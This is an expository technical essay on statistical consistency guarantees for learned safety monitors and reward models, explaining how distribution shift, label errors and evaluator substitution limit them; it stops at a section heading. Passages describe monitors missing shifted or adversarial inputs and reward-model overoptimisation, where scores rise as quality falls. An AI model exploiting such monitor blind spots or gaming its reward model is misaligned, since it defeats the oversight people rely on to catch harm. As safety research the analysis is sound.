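# Statistical consistency as a guarantee for learned safety monitors and reward models, and how distribution shift limits it

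## The argument from consistency, and the terms it uses

A learned monitor is a classifier that flags inputs, outputs or actions as harmful, and a reward model is a program that scores an AI system's outputs for quality. Developers train both on examples that somebody has already judged, so that the program can stand in for a judge who could never read everything. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, offers a guarantee for such programs called consistency, which means that the program's error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of training examples grows. The guarantee covers only inputs like the ones in training, so a large amount of training data is not by itself a reason to trust a monitor. In use, the monitor also meets new topics and people who are trying to get past it.

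### What the program has to copy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum whose moderators want to catch posts about cheating. They could label a few thousand old posts as about cheating or not, and a training algorithm could fit a classifier to those labels. The classifier would then check every new post. Monitors for chatbots work in much the same way. A guard model is a language model that reads a prompt or a response and returns a verdict such as "unsafe". An activation probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the chatbot's internal numerical states. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for the company's chatbot Claude in which a probe screens all traffic and a more powerful classifier judges the exchanges the probe flags.

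A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. For example, someone asks a chatbot to draft a complaint about a lost parcel, gets two drafts and picks the one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and fit a model that gives the preferred draft the higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual next step, in which developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-N sampling, which uses the reward model without changing the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

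The target judgement is the verdict that the program has to reproduce, such as "this answer is harmful". The training algorithm has no direct access to it and instead gets labels, which come from different sources. OpenAI explains that for traditional safety classifiers, people curate thousands of examples under a written policy, but the policy itself is not used in training. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". They had no thresholds for the two middle grades and used their own judgement, and the researchers then collapsed the scale to safe or harmful. For the guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026), human annotators provided the safe/unsafe labels, while the language model GPT-4.1 assigned the type of harm. Anthropic generates its training examples from written rules, under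 which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

So the target is partly a choice. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models, introduces a "Controversial" label for inputs that could reasonably be judged safe or unsafe depending on context or policy. The models match one public test set, Aegis, better when these inputs count as unsafe, and another, OpenAIMod, better when they count as safe.

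We also need to specify whether a monitor assesses the prompt or the whole exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompt and response from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled "malicious" were safe. Guard models scored up to 0.885 on the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, when they could read the response, but only between 0.05 and 0.51 when they had the prompt alone. A single language model supplied all the labels, including those in the test set, so the exact figures depend on that model's accuracy. The gap is still wide enough to show that a monitor could identify malicious prompts perfectly and yet be a poor guide to whether the exchange ends in harm.

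### Risk, Bayes risk and consistency

The definitions are standard, and they appear here much as von Luxburg and Schölkopf give them in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Write X for an input, such as a forum post, and Y for its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. (For a reward model, X is a pair of outputs and Y records which one the person preferred.) The training distribution P gives the probability of each combination of input and label, and the theory assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from it:

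$$(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)\sim P.$$

The deployment distribution Q does the same for the cases that the monitor meets in use:

$$(X,Y)\sim Q.$$

The risk of a rule f is its expected error. For a yes-or-no verdict that is simply the probability of a wrong one:

$$R_P(f)=\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,f(X)\neq Y\,].$$

Some error no rule can avoid, because moderators slip and because some posts divide them. Let η(x) be the probability that input x carries the label "harmful". The best possible rule sides with the likelier label on every input, and it is still wrong whenever the less likely label turns up. Its risk is the Bayes risk:

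$$R_P^{*}=\mathbb{E}_P\,[\min(\eta(X),\,1-\eta(X))].$$

Excess risk is the difference between the two:

$$R_P(f)-R_P^{*}.$$

Suppose the forum's moderators split evenly over 6% of posts and agree about all the others. Any rule will disagree with half of the labels on the divisive posts, so the Bayes risk is 3%. A monitor with an error of 4% then has an excess risk of 1 percentage point. In 10,000 posts it makes 400 errors. Of these, 300 are unavoidable, and better training could remove the other 100.

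Consistency concerns those 100. If $f_n$ is the rule that a learner produces from n examples, the learner is consistent when, for every margin ε above zero,

$$\Pr\,[\,R_P(f_n)-R_P^{*}>\varepsilon\,]\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

This means that for any ε > 0, the probability that the excess risk is larger than ε goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The 300 unavoidable errors remain, and the definition does not specify how many examples are needed to bring the excess risk down to a given level.

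Von Luxburg and Schölkopf warn that authors use "consistency" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a learner need only approach the best rule in the family it can choose from, though that rule may be bad if the family is too simple. Here "consistency" always means approaching the Bayes risk. A *universally* consistent learner does so for every P, provided the new cases come from the same P as the training examples. The guarantee therefore does not cover deployment under a different distribution.

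### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for trusting a learned monitor runs as follows.

1. The labels express the target judgement.
2. The learner is consistent.
3. Training data are plentiful, so the excess risk is already small.
4. Deployment resembles training: Q is close to P.
5. Therefore the monitor can be trusted in use.

"Trusted" has to mean "close to the best that any rule could do", because the Bayes risk remains even if every premise holds.

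The labelling practices above already give some reason to doubt the premise about labels, and "Evidence from deployed systems" examines it further in real products. "Theorems for matching training and deployment data" examines the premises about consistency and the amount of data. The premise that deployment resembles training needs the most scrutiny, and three sections address it. "Theorems for shifted inputs" proves that a shift can break the guarantee, "Reward models under optimisation: theorems and experiments" covers inputs selected by the model's own scores, and "Controlled experiments on safety monitors" reports how far performance falls in practice.

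### How deployment departs from training

The resemblance premise is one of the theory's basic assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it an essential assumption that training cases and new cases are independent draws from one distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf likewise list a fixed P among the framework's assumptions. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and more training data helps with only some kinds of shift.

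*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the forum example, suppose that exactly 100 of the 10,000 posts use a coded slang, and that the monitor's 100 avoidable errors are its errors on those posts. Its overall error is still 4%. If the slang then grows to 30% of posts, and moderators would judge each post just as before, the monitor's error rises to about 32% and its excess risk from 1 percentage point to 30. The density ratio, meaning how many times more probable an input is under Q than under P, is 30 for the slang posts, and the excess risk has grown by that factor.

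This is a common way for learned systems to fail. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by giving up accuracy on rare cases, which then become common somewhere else. Its example is a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients. In the forum's case, at least, more of the same kind of training data would eventually help, because it includes some slang posts.

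No such help is available for inputs that training never contained. Say the forum opens a Korean section, and there was no Korean in the training data. The support of P is the region of inputs to which P gives probability, and Korean posts lie outside it. Two rules that agree on every English post and disagree on every Korean one have exactly the same risk under P, so no quantity of examples from P can favour the right one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a lemma to this effect: outside the support, P does not determine the probability of a label given the input, and an average of that probability over a distribution that reaches outside is arbitrary. A classifier might do perfectly well on Korean all the same, for instance because its developers built it on a language model that handles both languages. The credit would then go to the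 language model, and consistency would have had no part in it. (With text, the border between "very rare" and "never" is also hard to draw.)

The correct label for the same input can also change, which is called concept shift. If the game's publisher decides to allow a certain add-on, posts that used to break the rules become harmless. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes. Moving a guard model from a strict platform to a permissive one also changes the correct labels, even if nobody rewrites a policy, as the "Controversial" inputs in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* illustrate. Training on more data with the old labels only makes the monitor reproduce those labels more closely.

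So far Q could have been settled in advance: Korean players arrive whatever the monitor does. Often, though, Q depends on the learned model. Players whose posts disappear work out which words to avoid, and the next month's posts look different because the monitor is there. *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents a formal device for this, the distribution map, which assigns to each model the data that arise once people deploy it. In the notation used here, Q becomes Q(f), and the quantity that matters is

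$$R_{Q(f)}(f).$$

Retraining does not fully solve distribution shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which a model fitted to the new distribution shifts it again once deployed.

The problem is especially acute for reward models because developers use their scores to decide which outputs the chatbot will produce. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training the chatbot towards high scores makes those answers more frequent, and picking the highest-scoring of N answers selects for them. The score may then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

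### Who relies on limit guarantees, and who objects

Serious safety proposals do include guarantees that hold only in a limit, though hardly anyone would defend the five-line argument word for word. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. The verifier may supply a proof, a bound on probability or an "asymptotic guarantee". The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. At Levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At Level 8, one can stop it after a finite time and know how much remains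 unchecked. The paper requires Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, so it accepts guarantees that hold only in a limit but does not count them as strong.

These limits differ from consistency, since they chiefly concern computing time and not the number of labelled examples. Dalrymple and colleagues also refuse the premise that deployment resembles training. One should assume that distributional shift will occur, they argue, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and they look to the world model to extend the guarantee beyond inputs that anyone has tested. (Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm, a related idea, have a section of their own.)

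The difficulty can return through the specification. "Harm" is vague and hard to express in logic, and one option Dalrymple and colleagues list is a logical specification in which neural networks supply the meaning of such concepts. A proof that a system never does anything a given network classes as harmful is only as useful as that network's classifications are accurate in the situations the system actually reaches. Dalrymple and colleagues also write that most sources of data cannot identify the underlying reward function even in infinite supply, which counts against the premise that labels express the target judgement. They add that a proxy for harm may diverge from harm once a system optimises for the proxy.

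The plainest objection to resting safety on learning theory comes from Thomas Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), a talk on safety engineering that does not single out guaranteed safe AI. Dietterich argues that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system operates mostly in a region that the data cover badly, its error there can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich proposes listing the scenarios in which the system has to work, deliberately collecting data for all of them, and checking the learned function between the data points. This approach suits a lorry on a motorway better than a chatbot because, as Dietterich acknowledges, general-purpose AI has no defined domain of operation outside narrow applications. Developers of a monitor for it therefore have no complete list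 of scenarios to cover.

The National Academies committee, whose study excluded chatbots, similarly found that learned components in cars, medical robots and power grids rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It notes that safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion, while the best image classifier it cites gets 97.0% right on a standard test. Even if deployment matched training exactly, consistency could remove only the part of such a gap that is excess risk. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what they are, since disputes over borderline posts are tolerable on a forum, but a monitor for weapons instructions has much less room for error.

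## Theorems for matching training and deployment data

If Q equals P, next month's forum posts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The argument from consistency is strongest in this case because its premise that deployment data resemble training data holds exactly. Some learners are consistent for every P. It is less clear whether guard models are among them, and even a consistent learner can produce a monitor that catches no rare harms.

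### Stone's theorem

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is one of the simplest learners. It stores the labelled posts as points in space, with d numbers for each post, and judges a new post by a majority vote among the k stored posts closest to it. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that this rule is universally consistent as long as k grows with n, but more slowly than n:

$$k\to\infty,\quad k/n\to 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\,[R_P(f_n)]\to R_P^{*}\quad\text{for every } P.$$

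This was the first universal consistency result for any rule, according to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, whose proof runs roughly as follows. The share of "harmful" labels among the k neighbours, written $\eta_n(x)$, is an estimate of the true probability η(x), and the rule flags the post when this share is above one half. Writing $X_{(i)}$ and $Y_{(i)}$ for the i-th nearest post and its label, we can split the estimate's error into two parts:

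$$\eta_n(x)-\eta(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(Y_{(i)}-\eta(X_{(i)})\big)+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\eta(X_{(i)})-\eta(x)\big).$$

The first sum is the error from randomness in the labels. Its mean square is at most 1/k, so it shrinks as k grows. The second sum arises because the neighbours differ from x. As k/n shrinks, the neighbours get closer to x, and their label probabilities approach η(x) wherever η is continuous. If η is discontinuous, the proof replaces it with a continuous function that is close to it on average. A geometric lemma then limits how often the neighbours fall where this approximation is poor.

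Taking k as the square root of n satisfies both conditions. With 10,000 labelled posts, the rule uses 100 neighbours, or 1% of the store, and luck typically moves the estimate by at most 5 percentage points. With a million posts, it uses 1,000 neighbours, or 0.1% of the store, and luck typically moves the estimate by at most 1.6 points. If k stays at 1, luck never averages out. Kontorovich and Weiss (2018), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, recount a 1967 result by Cover and Hart that the error of the one-neighbour rule converges to a value between R* and 2R*(1 − R*). If the Bayes risk is 3%, that value could be up to 5.8%.

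The theorem covers some strange cases. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, half of them drawn from a list of all the rationals, and each number is labeled rational or irrational. Irrationals lie arbitrarily close to every rational, but the error still tends to zero as the training set grows.

### From a smooth training loss to classification error

Nobody trains a guard model by counting its wrong verdicts. The count moves in jumps, so it gives a training algorithm no hint about which small adjustment would help. Developers minimise a smooth stand-in instead, called a surrogate loss. Let s(x) be the model's score for input x, with a positive score meaning "flag", and write the label as y = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The product m = y·s(x) is positive when the verdict is right. The logistic loss, better known to users of neural networks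 as cross-entropy, is

$$\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),$$

and the surrogate risk $R_\varphi(s)$ is its average under P.

A low surrogate risk is useful only if it implies a low error rate. Zhang (2004) showed how close the minimisers of several convex losses come to the Bayes risk. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gave a general relationship between excess surrogate risk and excess classification risk. It identified the necessary condition, classification calibration, which requires that for any input whose two labels are not equally likely, the lowest expected loss among scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among scores with the right sign. A convex loss meets this condition if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there, a test restated in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*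 (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009). The logistic loss passes, with slope −1/2 at zero. The loss max(0, −m), which is positive only for wrong verdicts, fails because it has a corner at zero. A model can minimise that loss by scoring every input 0, without distinguishing between any of them.

The squared loss is the easiest to work through. Here the model outputs an estimate $\eta_n(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared difference from the 0-or-1 label. The excess surrogate risk is then exactly the mean squared error of $\eta_n$ as an estimate of η, and Devroye and colleagues derive

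$$R_P(f_n)-R_P^{*}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\eta_n(X)-\eta(X))^2\big]}.$$

When the trained rule and the best rule disagree on an input x, the trained rule's chance of error is higher by 2|η(x) − 1/2|. They can disagree only if η(x) and $\eta_n(x)$ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so the estimate must be off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|. The extra error is therefore at most twice the estimation error. Averaging over inputs gives the bound, because the mean estimation error is never larger than its root mean square.

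Suppose moderators would call a certain kind of post cheating 60% of the time, and the model estimates 45%. The model lets these posts through and is wrong about 60% of them, while the best rule would flag them and be wrong about 40%. The excess is 20 percentage points, and the bound is 30. If the model had estimated 99% instead, its squared error would be much larger, but its classification would still be the best available. An estimation error adds to classification risk only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 50%. This is why, as Devroye and colleagues prove, excess classification risk falls to zero faster than the root mean squared error whenever that error falls to zero.

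Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed excess risk requires cutting the mean squared error by a factor of four. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 1 percentage point, the mean squared error has to be 0.000025. (If the Bayes risk is zero, a better inequality applies and 0.0025 is enough.) Zhong (2025) proves in the dissertation *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that bounds for smooth losses of this general kind, including the logistic loss, all scale as the square root of the excess surrogate risk when that risk is near zero.

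### Models that cannot represent every rule

All this assumes that the learner can choose among all possible rules. Real learners choose from a restricted class, written H, such as linear functions or networks of a given size and shape. Within such a class, minimizing even a calibrated loss can produce a very poor rule.

For example, a monitor might score each post as w·x, where x is one measured feature and w is a weight set by training, and flag the post as harmful if the score is positive. In 90% of posts, x is 1 if the post is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. In the other 10%, x is −20 if the post is harmful and 20 if it is harmless. Any positive w errs on 10% of posts, the lowest error rate possible for any w. But the logistic loss grows with the size of a mistake, so the few large values dominate it. The loss is lowest when w is about −0.06, and the monitor then errs on 90% of posts.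 Even unlimited data would not fix this, because training would still converge to that w.

Zhong's subject is guarantees that take the class into account, called H-consistency bounds. They compare the trained rule h with the best that H can offer, on both sides of the inequality. In a slightly simplified form,

$$R_P(h)-R_P^{*}(H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h)-R_\varphi^{*}(H)+M_\varphi(H)\big),$$

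where $R^{*}(H)$ is the lowest risk within the class and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss. The older notion of H-consistency requires only that one difference go to zero when the other does. The bound also applies to a model that has not reached the minimum, as no model trained on a finite sample has.

The term $M_\varphi(H)$ is the minimizability gap, the difference between the lowest surrogate risk that a single member of H can reach and the lowest average surrogate loss possible if a different member of H could be chosen for each input. In the one-feature example, choosing w separately for each post reduces the loss to almost zero, while a single w cannot get it below about 0.68. The gap is therefore about 0.68, which is too large for the bound to rule out the bad monitor. When H contains every possible rule, the gap is zero for the losses discussed here. For a restricted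 class, the gap depends on P, and Zhong writes that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise it.

Guarantees are weaker for adversarial error, which counts a mistake whenever some small change to the input would produce a wrong verdict. Zhong proves that, under mild assumptions about the hypothesis class, the convex losses commonly used to reduce this error have no non-trivial H-consistency bound.

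### What more data removes

Let $\hat f$ be the monitor that training actually delivers, and $f_n$ the rule in H that minimises the training loss exactly. The excess risk then has three parts:

$$R_P(\hat f)-R_P^{*}=\underbrace{R_P(\hat f)-R_P(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R_P(f_n)-R_P^{*}(H)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R_P^{*}(H)-R_P^{*}}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

More labelled examples reduce the estimation error, provided the surrogate loss suits the class. In the one-feature example it does not, and 80 percentage points of estimation error remain however many examples are added. More examples do not reduce the approximation error, which needs a richer class, or directly reduce the optimisation error, which needs better or longer training. If 60 of the forum monitor's 100 avoidable errors came from approximation, 30 from estimation and 10 from optimisation, unlimited labelled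 posts would remove 30.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this limitation because the set of rules they can express grows automatically with the data, whereas developers have to enlarge a neural network deliberately.

The part of the theory about the loss function applies fairly well to a guard model with billions of weights. Cross-entropy is calibrated, and Zhong gives bounds for it that hold for broad classes of models, although the explicit results for neural networks in binary classification concern networks with one hidden layer. The theory lacks a proof that training a large network brings its surrogate risk close to the minimum under P. The classical proof method uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that when this dimension is infinite, no non-trivial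 guarantee holds for all distributions. It is finite for a network of fixed size, but it grows with the number of weights. When weights far outnumber labelled examples, the classical bound on the error typically exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative, even though large networks often do well on new data.

A further complication is that a network learns its internal features together with the classifier that uses them. Nguyen and colleagues study a version of this problem in which a compression step maps each input to one of a limited set of codes, and the same loss selects both the compression and the classifier. Calibration is then no longer enough. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), still leads to the Bayes risk, but the logistic loss in general does not, because it can rank two compressions differently from classification error. This need not affect a network that keeps all the relevant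 information, but it shows that a consistency theorem for fixed features may not hold for learned ones.

Activation probes are closer to what the theorems describe. A linear probe has perhaps a few thousand weights, its input features are fixed, and the logistic loss has no local minima that aren't also global, so optimisation and estimation error can both be small. The approximation error may still be large. The Bayes risk may be large too, because even the best possible probe can use only the information in the chatbot's internal states.

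### No sample size is enough for every distribution

A universally consistent learner can still have a large excess risk when training data are plentiful. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error for Finite Sample Size*, proved that for any learner, any fixed sample size n and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 − ε.

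The construction in the later textbook is short. Take K possible posts, all equally likely, and fix the label of each by tossing a coin once. The Bayes risk is zero, since every post has a definite label. A learner with n examples has no information about the posts outside its sample, so on those it can only guess. Averaged over the coin tosses, its error is at least

$$\tfrac12\,(1-1/K)^n,$$

and some particular set of tosses must be at least that bad. With a million examples and 100 million possible posts, this comes to 49.5%.

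The bad distribution changes with n. On any one distribution the excess risk still goes to zero, but no speed is guaranteed. Devroye showed that for any sequence of positive numbers shrinking to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution on which the learner's excess risk is above the sequence infinitely often. The textbook proves a stronger version for sequences that start at 1/16 or below, in which the excess risk is above the sequence at every n. The error can also rise as examples are added, and Devroye and colleagues give a case in which the one-neighbour rule does worse with two examples than with one.

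Real posts are not labelled by coin toss, of course. Similar posts tend to get similar labels, and assumptions of that kind do yield rates. One bound that Kontorovich and Weiss quote puts the expected error of the k-nearest-neighbour rule at no more than

$$\big(1+\sqrt{8/k}\,\big)R_P^{*}+(6L+k)\,n^{-1/(d+1)},$$

where L limits how fast η can change from place to place and d measures the dimension of the input space. With L = 1, k = 10 and a modest d = 10, the last term falls to 1 percentage point at about 10³⁵ examples. The true error may well be far lower than this, but nobody can read it off the formula, because R* and L are unknown. Devroye and colleagues make the same complaint about smoothness assumptions in general: no amount of data can reveal whether η really is, for example, twice differentiable.

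Developers can certify a finished monitor's error rate by testing it on m fresh labelled examples from P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. This works for any monitor, consistent or not, however it was trained. The test estimates the total error but not the excess risk, because the Bayes risk remains unknown.

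### Rare harm disappears in the average

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.01%, which would be excellent on most tasks, but its recall (the share of harmful inputs it flags) is zero. A second monitor flags every harmful input and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Most developers would strongly prefer the second monitor, even though its error rate is about 0.1%, ten times that of the first.

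Consistency concerns this same average, so a monitor can have an excess risk of 0.01% and still miss every harmful input. Even a rule that attains the Bayes risk can have zero recall. This happens if the harmful inputs are all requests of a kind that is harmful 30% of the time, and nothing in the text distinguishes the harmful ones from the innocent ones. The rule with the lowest error rate then lets all of these requests through.

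Developers can easily fix part of this by giving misses more weight than false alarms. If a miss has 99 times the weight, the best rule flags any input with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and a learner that estimates η consistently will approach that rule as well. But reweighting does not add harmful examples, and a million random inputs still contain only about 100 of them.

The same shortage limits testing. The 1.2-point margin from 10,000 test examples is 120 times the rate of harm. Estimating recall to within 5 points by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 600 harmful cases, and finding those by random sampling would mean labelling about 6 million inputs. The practical solution is to collect or generate harmful examples deliberately, but then the training distribution no longer matches deployment, and the theorems discussed here no longer apply to the monitor.

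### The limit inherits the labellers' mistakes

Random slips by labellers do surprisingly little damage. Devroye and colleagues analyse a case in which labels flip by chance, from harmless to harmful with probability p and from harmful to harmless with probability q. Both are below one half, and neither depends on the input. The best rule for the corrupted labels then has a true error of at most

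$$R_P^{*}\left(1+\frac{2|p-q|}{1-2\max(p,q)}\right).$$

Labellers may wrongly mark a fraction p of harmless posts as harmful and overlook a fraction q of harmful ones. If p and q are equal and below 50%, these mistakes don't raise the classifier's error rate in the limit of unlimited training data. If p is 5% and q is 25%, a classifier trained on these labels can have an error rate of 5.4% in that limit, even when the Bayes risk, the lowest achievable error rate, is 3%.

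Labelling mistakes that depend on the input can lead a consistent learner to the wrong rule. If the moderators recognise the forum's coded slang only one time in five, they label 80% of the offending slang posts "harmless". A consistent learner converges on the majority label and so, in the limit, passes all of these posts, including the fifth that the moderators caught. A test set labelled by the same moderators would not expose the problem, because the 20% of these posts on which they and the monitor disagree would look like unavoidable error, and the monitor would appear to be as good as any rule could be. The same holds when a language model supplies the labels and systematically misjudges some kind of input.

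The format of the labels can also introduce errors. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises an earlier cost model, which is like a reward model except that a higher score means more harm. Its developers trained it largely on annotators' judgements of which of two answers was less safe. When both answers are harmless, this training still pushes one of them towards a higher harm score. Each answer also had a safe-or-unsafe label, but the comparisons outweigh these labels because ten answers to one prompt give 45 pairs and only 10 labels. The paper shows cases where the scores differ sharply from expert judgement, with heavy penalties for certain terms regardless of context. In principle, two harmless answers would get equal scores if annotators chose between them at random. If annotators consistently dislike one style of harmless answer, more comparisons reinforce the difference in scores.

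### Certificates that rely on a learned evaluator

Testing can certify what consistency cannot, so developers may want to use it to certify whole AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this for chatbots. Its method splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected harmfulness that holds with a chosen probability. Human judgement is expensive, so a test with tens of thousands of responses usually needs a learned evaluator, a model that judges in place of people.

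*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (ICLR 2026) identifies this substitution as a critical failure mode in a broad family of methods that attach probabilistic guarantees to alignment training. It finds that learned evaluators or inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that the proofs rule out, so a system may appear certified while it violates the safety constraint. This might happen, for example, if the evaluator learned from the same data later used to test safety. Its scores on those data would then not be independent evidence, and the usual formula would understate the margin of error. The paper also derives conditions under which a valid certificate can be recovered.

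A simpler problem is that the evaluator makes mistakes, and this one has a known correction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small calibration set and use it to estimate two properties of the evaluator: its recall, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose the system must fail less than a fraction α of the time. The share of outputs that the evaluator flags should then be below

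$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{recall}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

If the limit on a system's failure rate is 5%, and the evaluator has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected limit on the flag rate is 3.45%. A developer who instead accepted any flag rate under 5% could approve a system that fails 8% of the time.

Feng and colleagues lower the limit further to allow for uncertainty in the two estimated rates. Suppose the evaluator judges 10,000 outputs and people label 1,000, of which 50 are failures. At 95% confidence, their formula lets a system pass only if the evaluator flags no more than about 2.6% of its outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 3.3%. If the two rates were known exactly, a system with a failure rate of 4.4% could pass. An ordinary test on the 1,000 human labels alone would set the limit at a failure rate of about 3.9%, so in this case the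 developer would do better to ignore the evaluator. Feng and colleagues work out how good an evaluator has to be before it helps. They also test the method on data sets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, and the results match the theory.

The correction assumes that the evaluator's recall and false positive rate are the same on the calibration set as on the outputs under test. This is reasonable if both are random samples from the same source, but not once someone trains the chatbot to score well with that evaluator, because overoptimisation can then lower the evaluator's recall.

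*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats alignment as a sampling problem over requirements. Developers draw some requirements from a chosen distribution, train the system to meet them, and ask how well it meets the ones they did not draw. Here too, all the guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution. A generator that adapts its requirements to the system's behaviour might find more revealing ones, but the paper notes that this would need an analysis that does not assume a fixed distribution.

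## Theorems for shifted inputs

When Q differs from P, a small excess risk under P does not by itself guarantee a small excess risk under Q. The excess risk under Q also depends on how much probability Q gives to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and on whether somebody chose those inputs after seeing how the monitor behaves. The derivations begin with covariate shift, where η(x), the probability of the label "harmful", is the same under P and Q, and cover changed labels later.

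### A ceiling on the density ratio

Let f* be the best possible rule. Where a trained rule f disagrees with it, the chance of error is higher, as before, by 2|η(x) − 1/2|. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, write the excess risk under Q as the average of this penalty:

$$R_Q(f)-R_Q^{*}=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\,2|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\cdot\mathbf 1\{f(X)\neq f^{*}(X)\}\big].$$

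Let ρ(x) be the density ratio at x. An average over Q is the same as an average over P in which each input counts ρ(x) times. The penalty itself does not change, because η and f* are the same under both. So if ρ(x) is never larger than some number B,

$$R_Q(f)-R_Q^{*}\;\le\;B\,\big(R_P(f)-R_P^{*}\big).$$

If a monitor has an excess risk of 0.1% under P and B is 50, its excess risk in deployment is at most 5%. If B is 1,000, the bound is 100%, which every monitor satisfies. The bound can't be improved in general, because the forum example reaches it. The slang posts there had a ratio of 30 and accounted for all of the avoidable errors, so the excess risk rose by a factor of exactly 30.

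With a consistent learner, the right-hand side goes to zero for any fixed B. It does so for every Q with a ratio of at most B simultaneously, so an opponent who picks the worst of these distributions after training gains nothing in the limit. (Best-of-N selection is a shift of this kind, since it makes no answer more than N times as probable.)

### Ratios with no ceiling

Many shifts have no largest ratio. Fix one such Q and choose a cut-off B. On inputs with a ratio up to B, the argument above still works. On the rest, assume the worst, which is that the monitor is always wrong:

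$$R_Q(f_n)-R_Q^{*}\;\le\;B\,\big(R_P(f_n)-R_P^{*}\big)+Q\big(\rho(X)>B\big).$$

If Q gives zero probability to every set of inputs that has zero probability under P, we can make the last term as small as we like by raising B. Suppose the last term is 1% at B = 1,000. Once training reduces the excess risk under P to 0.001%, the other term is also 1%, so the excess risk under Q is at most 2%. The same steps work for any target above zero, so the excess risk under Q still tends to zero.

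This argument gives no rate, and the convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose posts come in numbered kinds, and a monitor learns the correct verdict for a kind only by seeing an example of it. In training (P), kind 1 makes up half of all posts, kind 2 a quarter, kind 3 an eighth and so on. In deployment (Q), the share of kind k is proportional to 1/k². After about a million training examples, about one in 700,000 new posts from P is of a kind the monitor has never seen, compared with 2.9% of posts from Q. A trillion examples would reduce the share under Q only to about 1.5%.

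The condition about zero probability is called absolute continuity, and it is slightly stricter than requiring Q to stay within the support of P. Kpotufe and Martinet give an example where P is uniform over a cube and Q is uniform over a flat plane cutting through it. Every point of the plane has training data arbitrarily close by, so the plane lies in the support of P. But P gives the plane zero probability, so a rule could be wrong everywhere on it without changing its risk under P. For text, the two conditions are equivalent, because the set of finite texts is countable and each text in the support has positive probability. The ratios may still be extremely large, since hardly any long message occurs twice.

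### Inputs that training never contains

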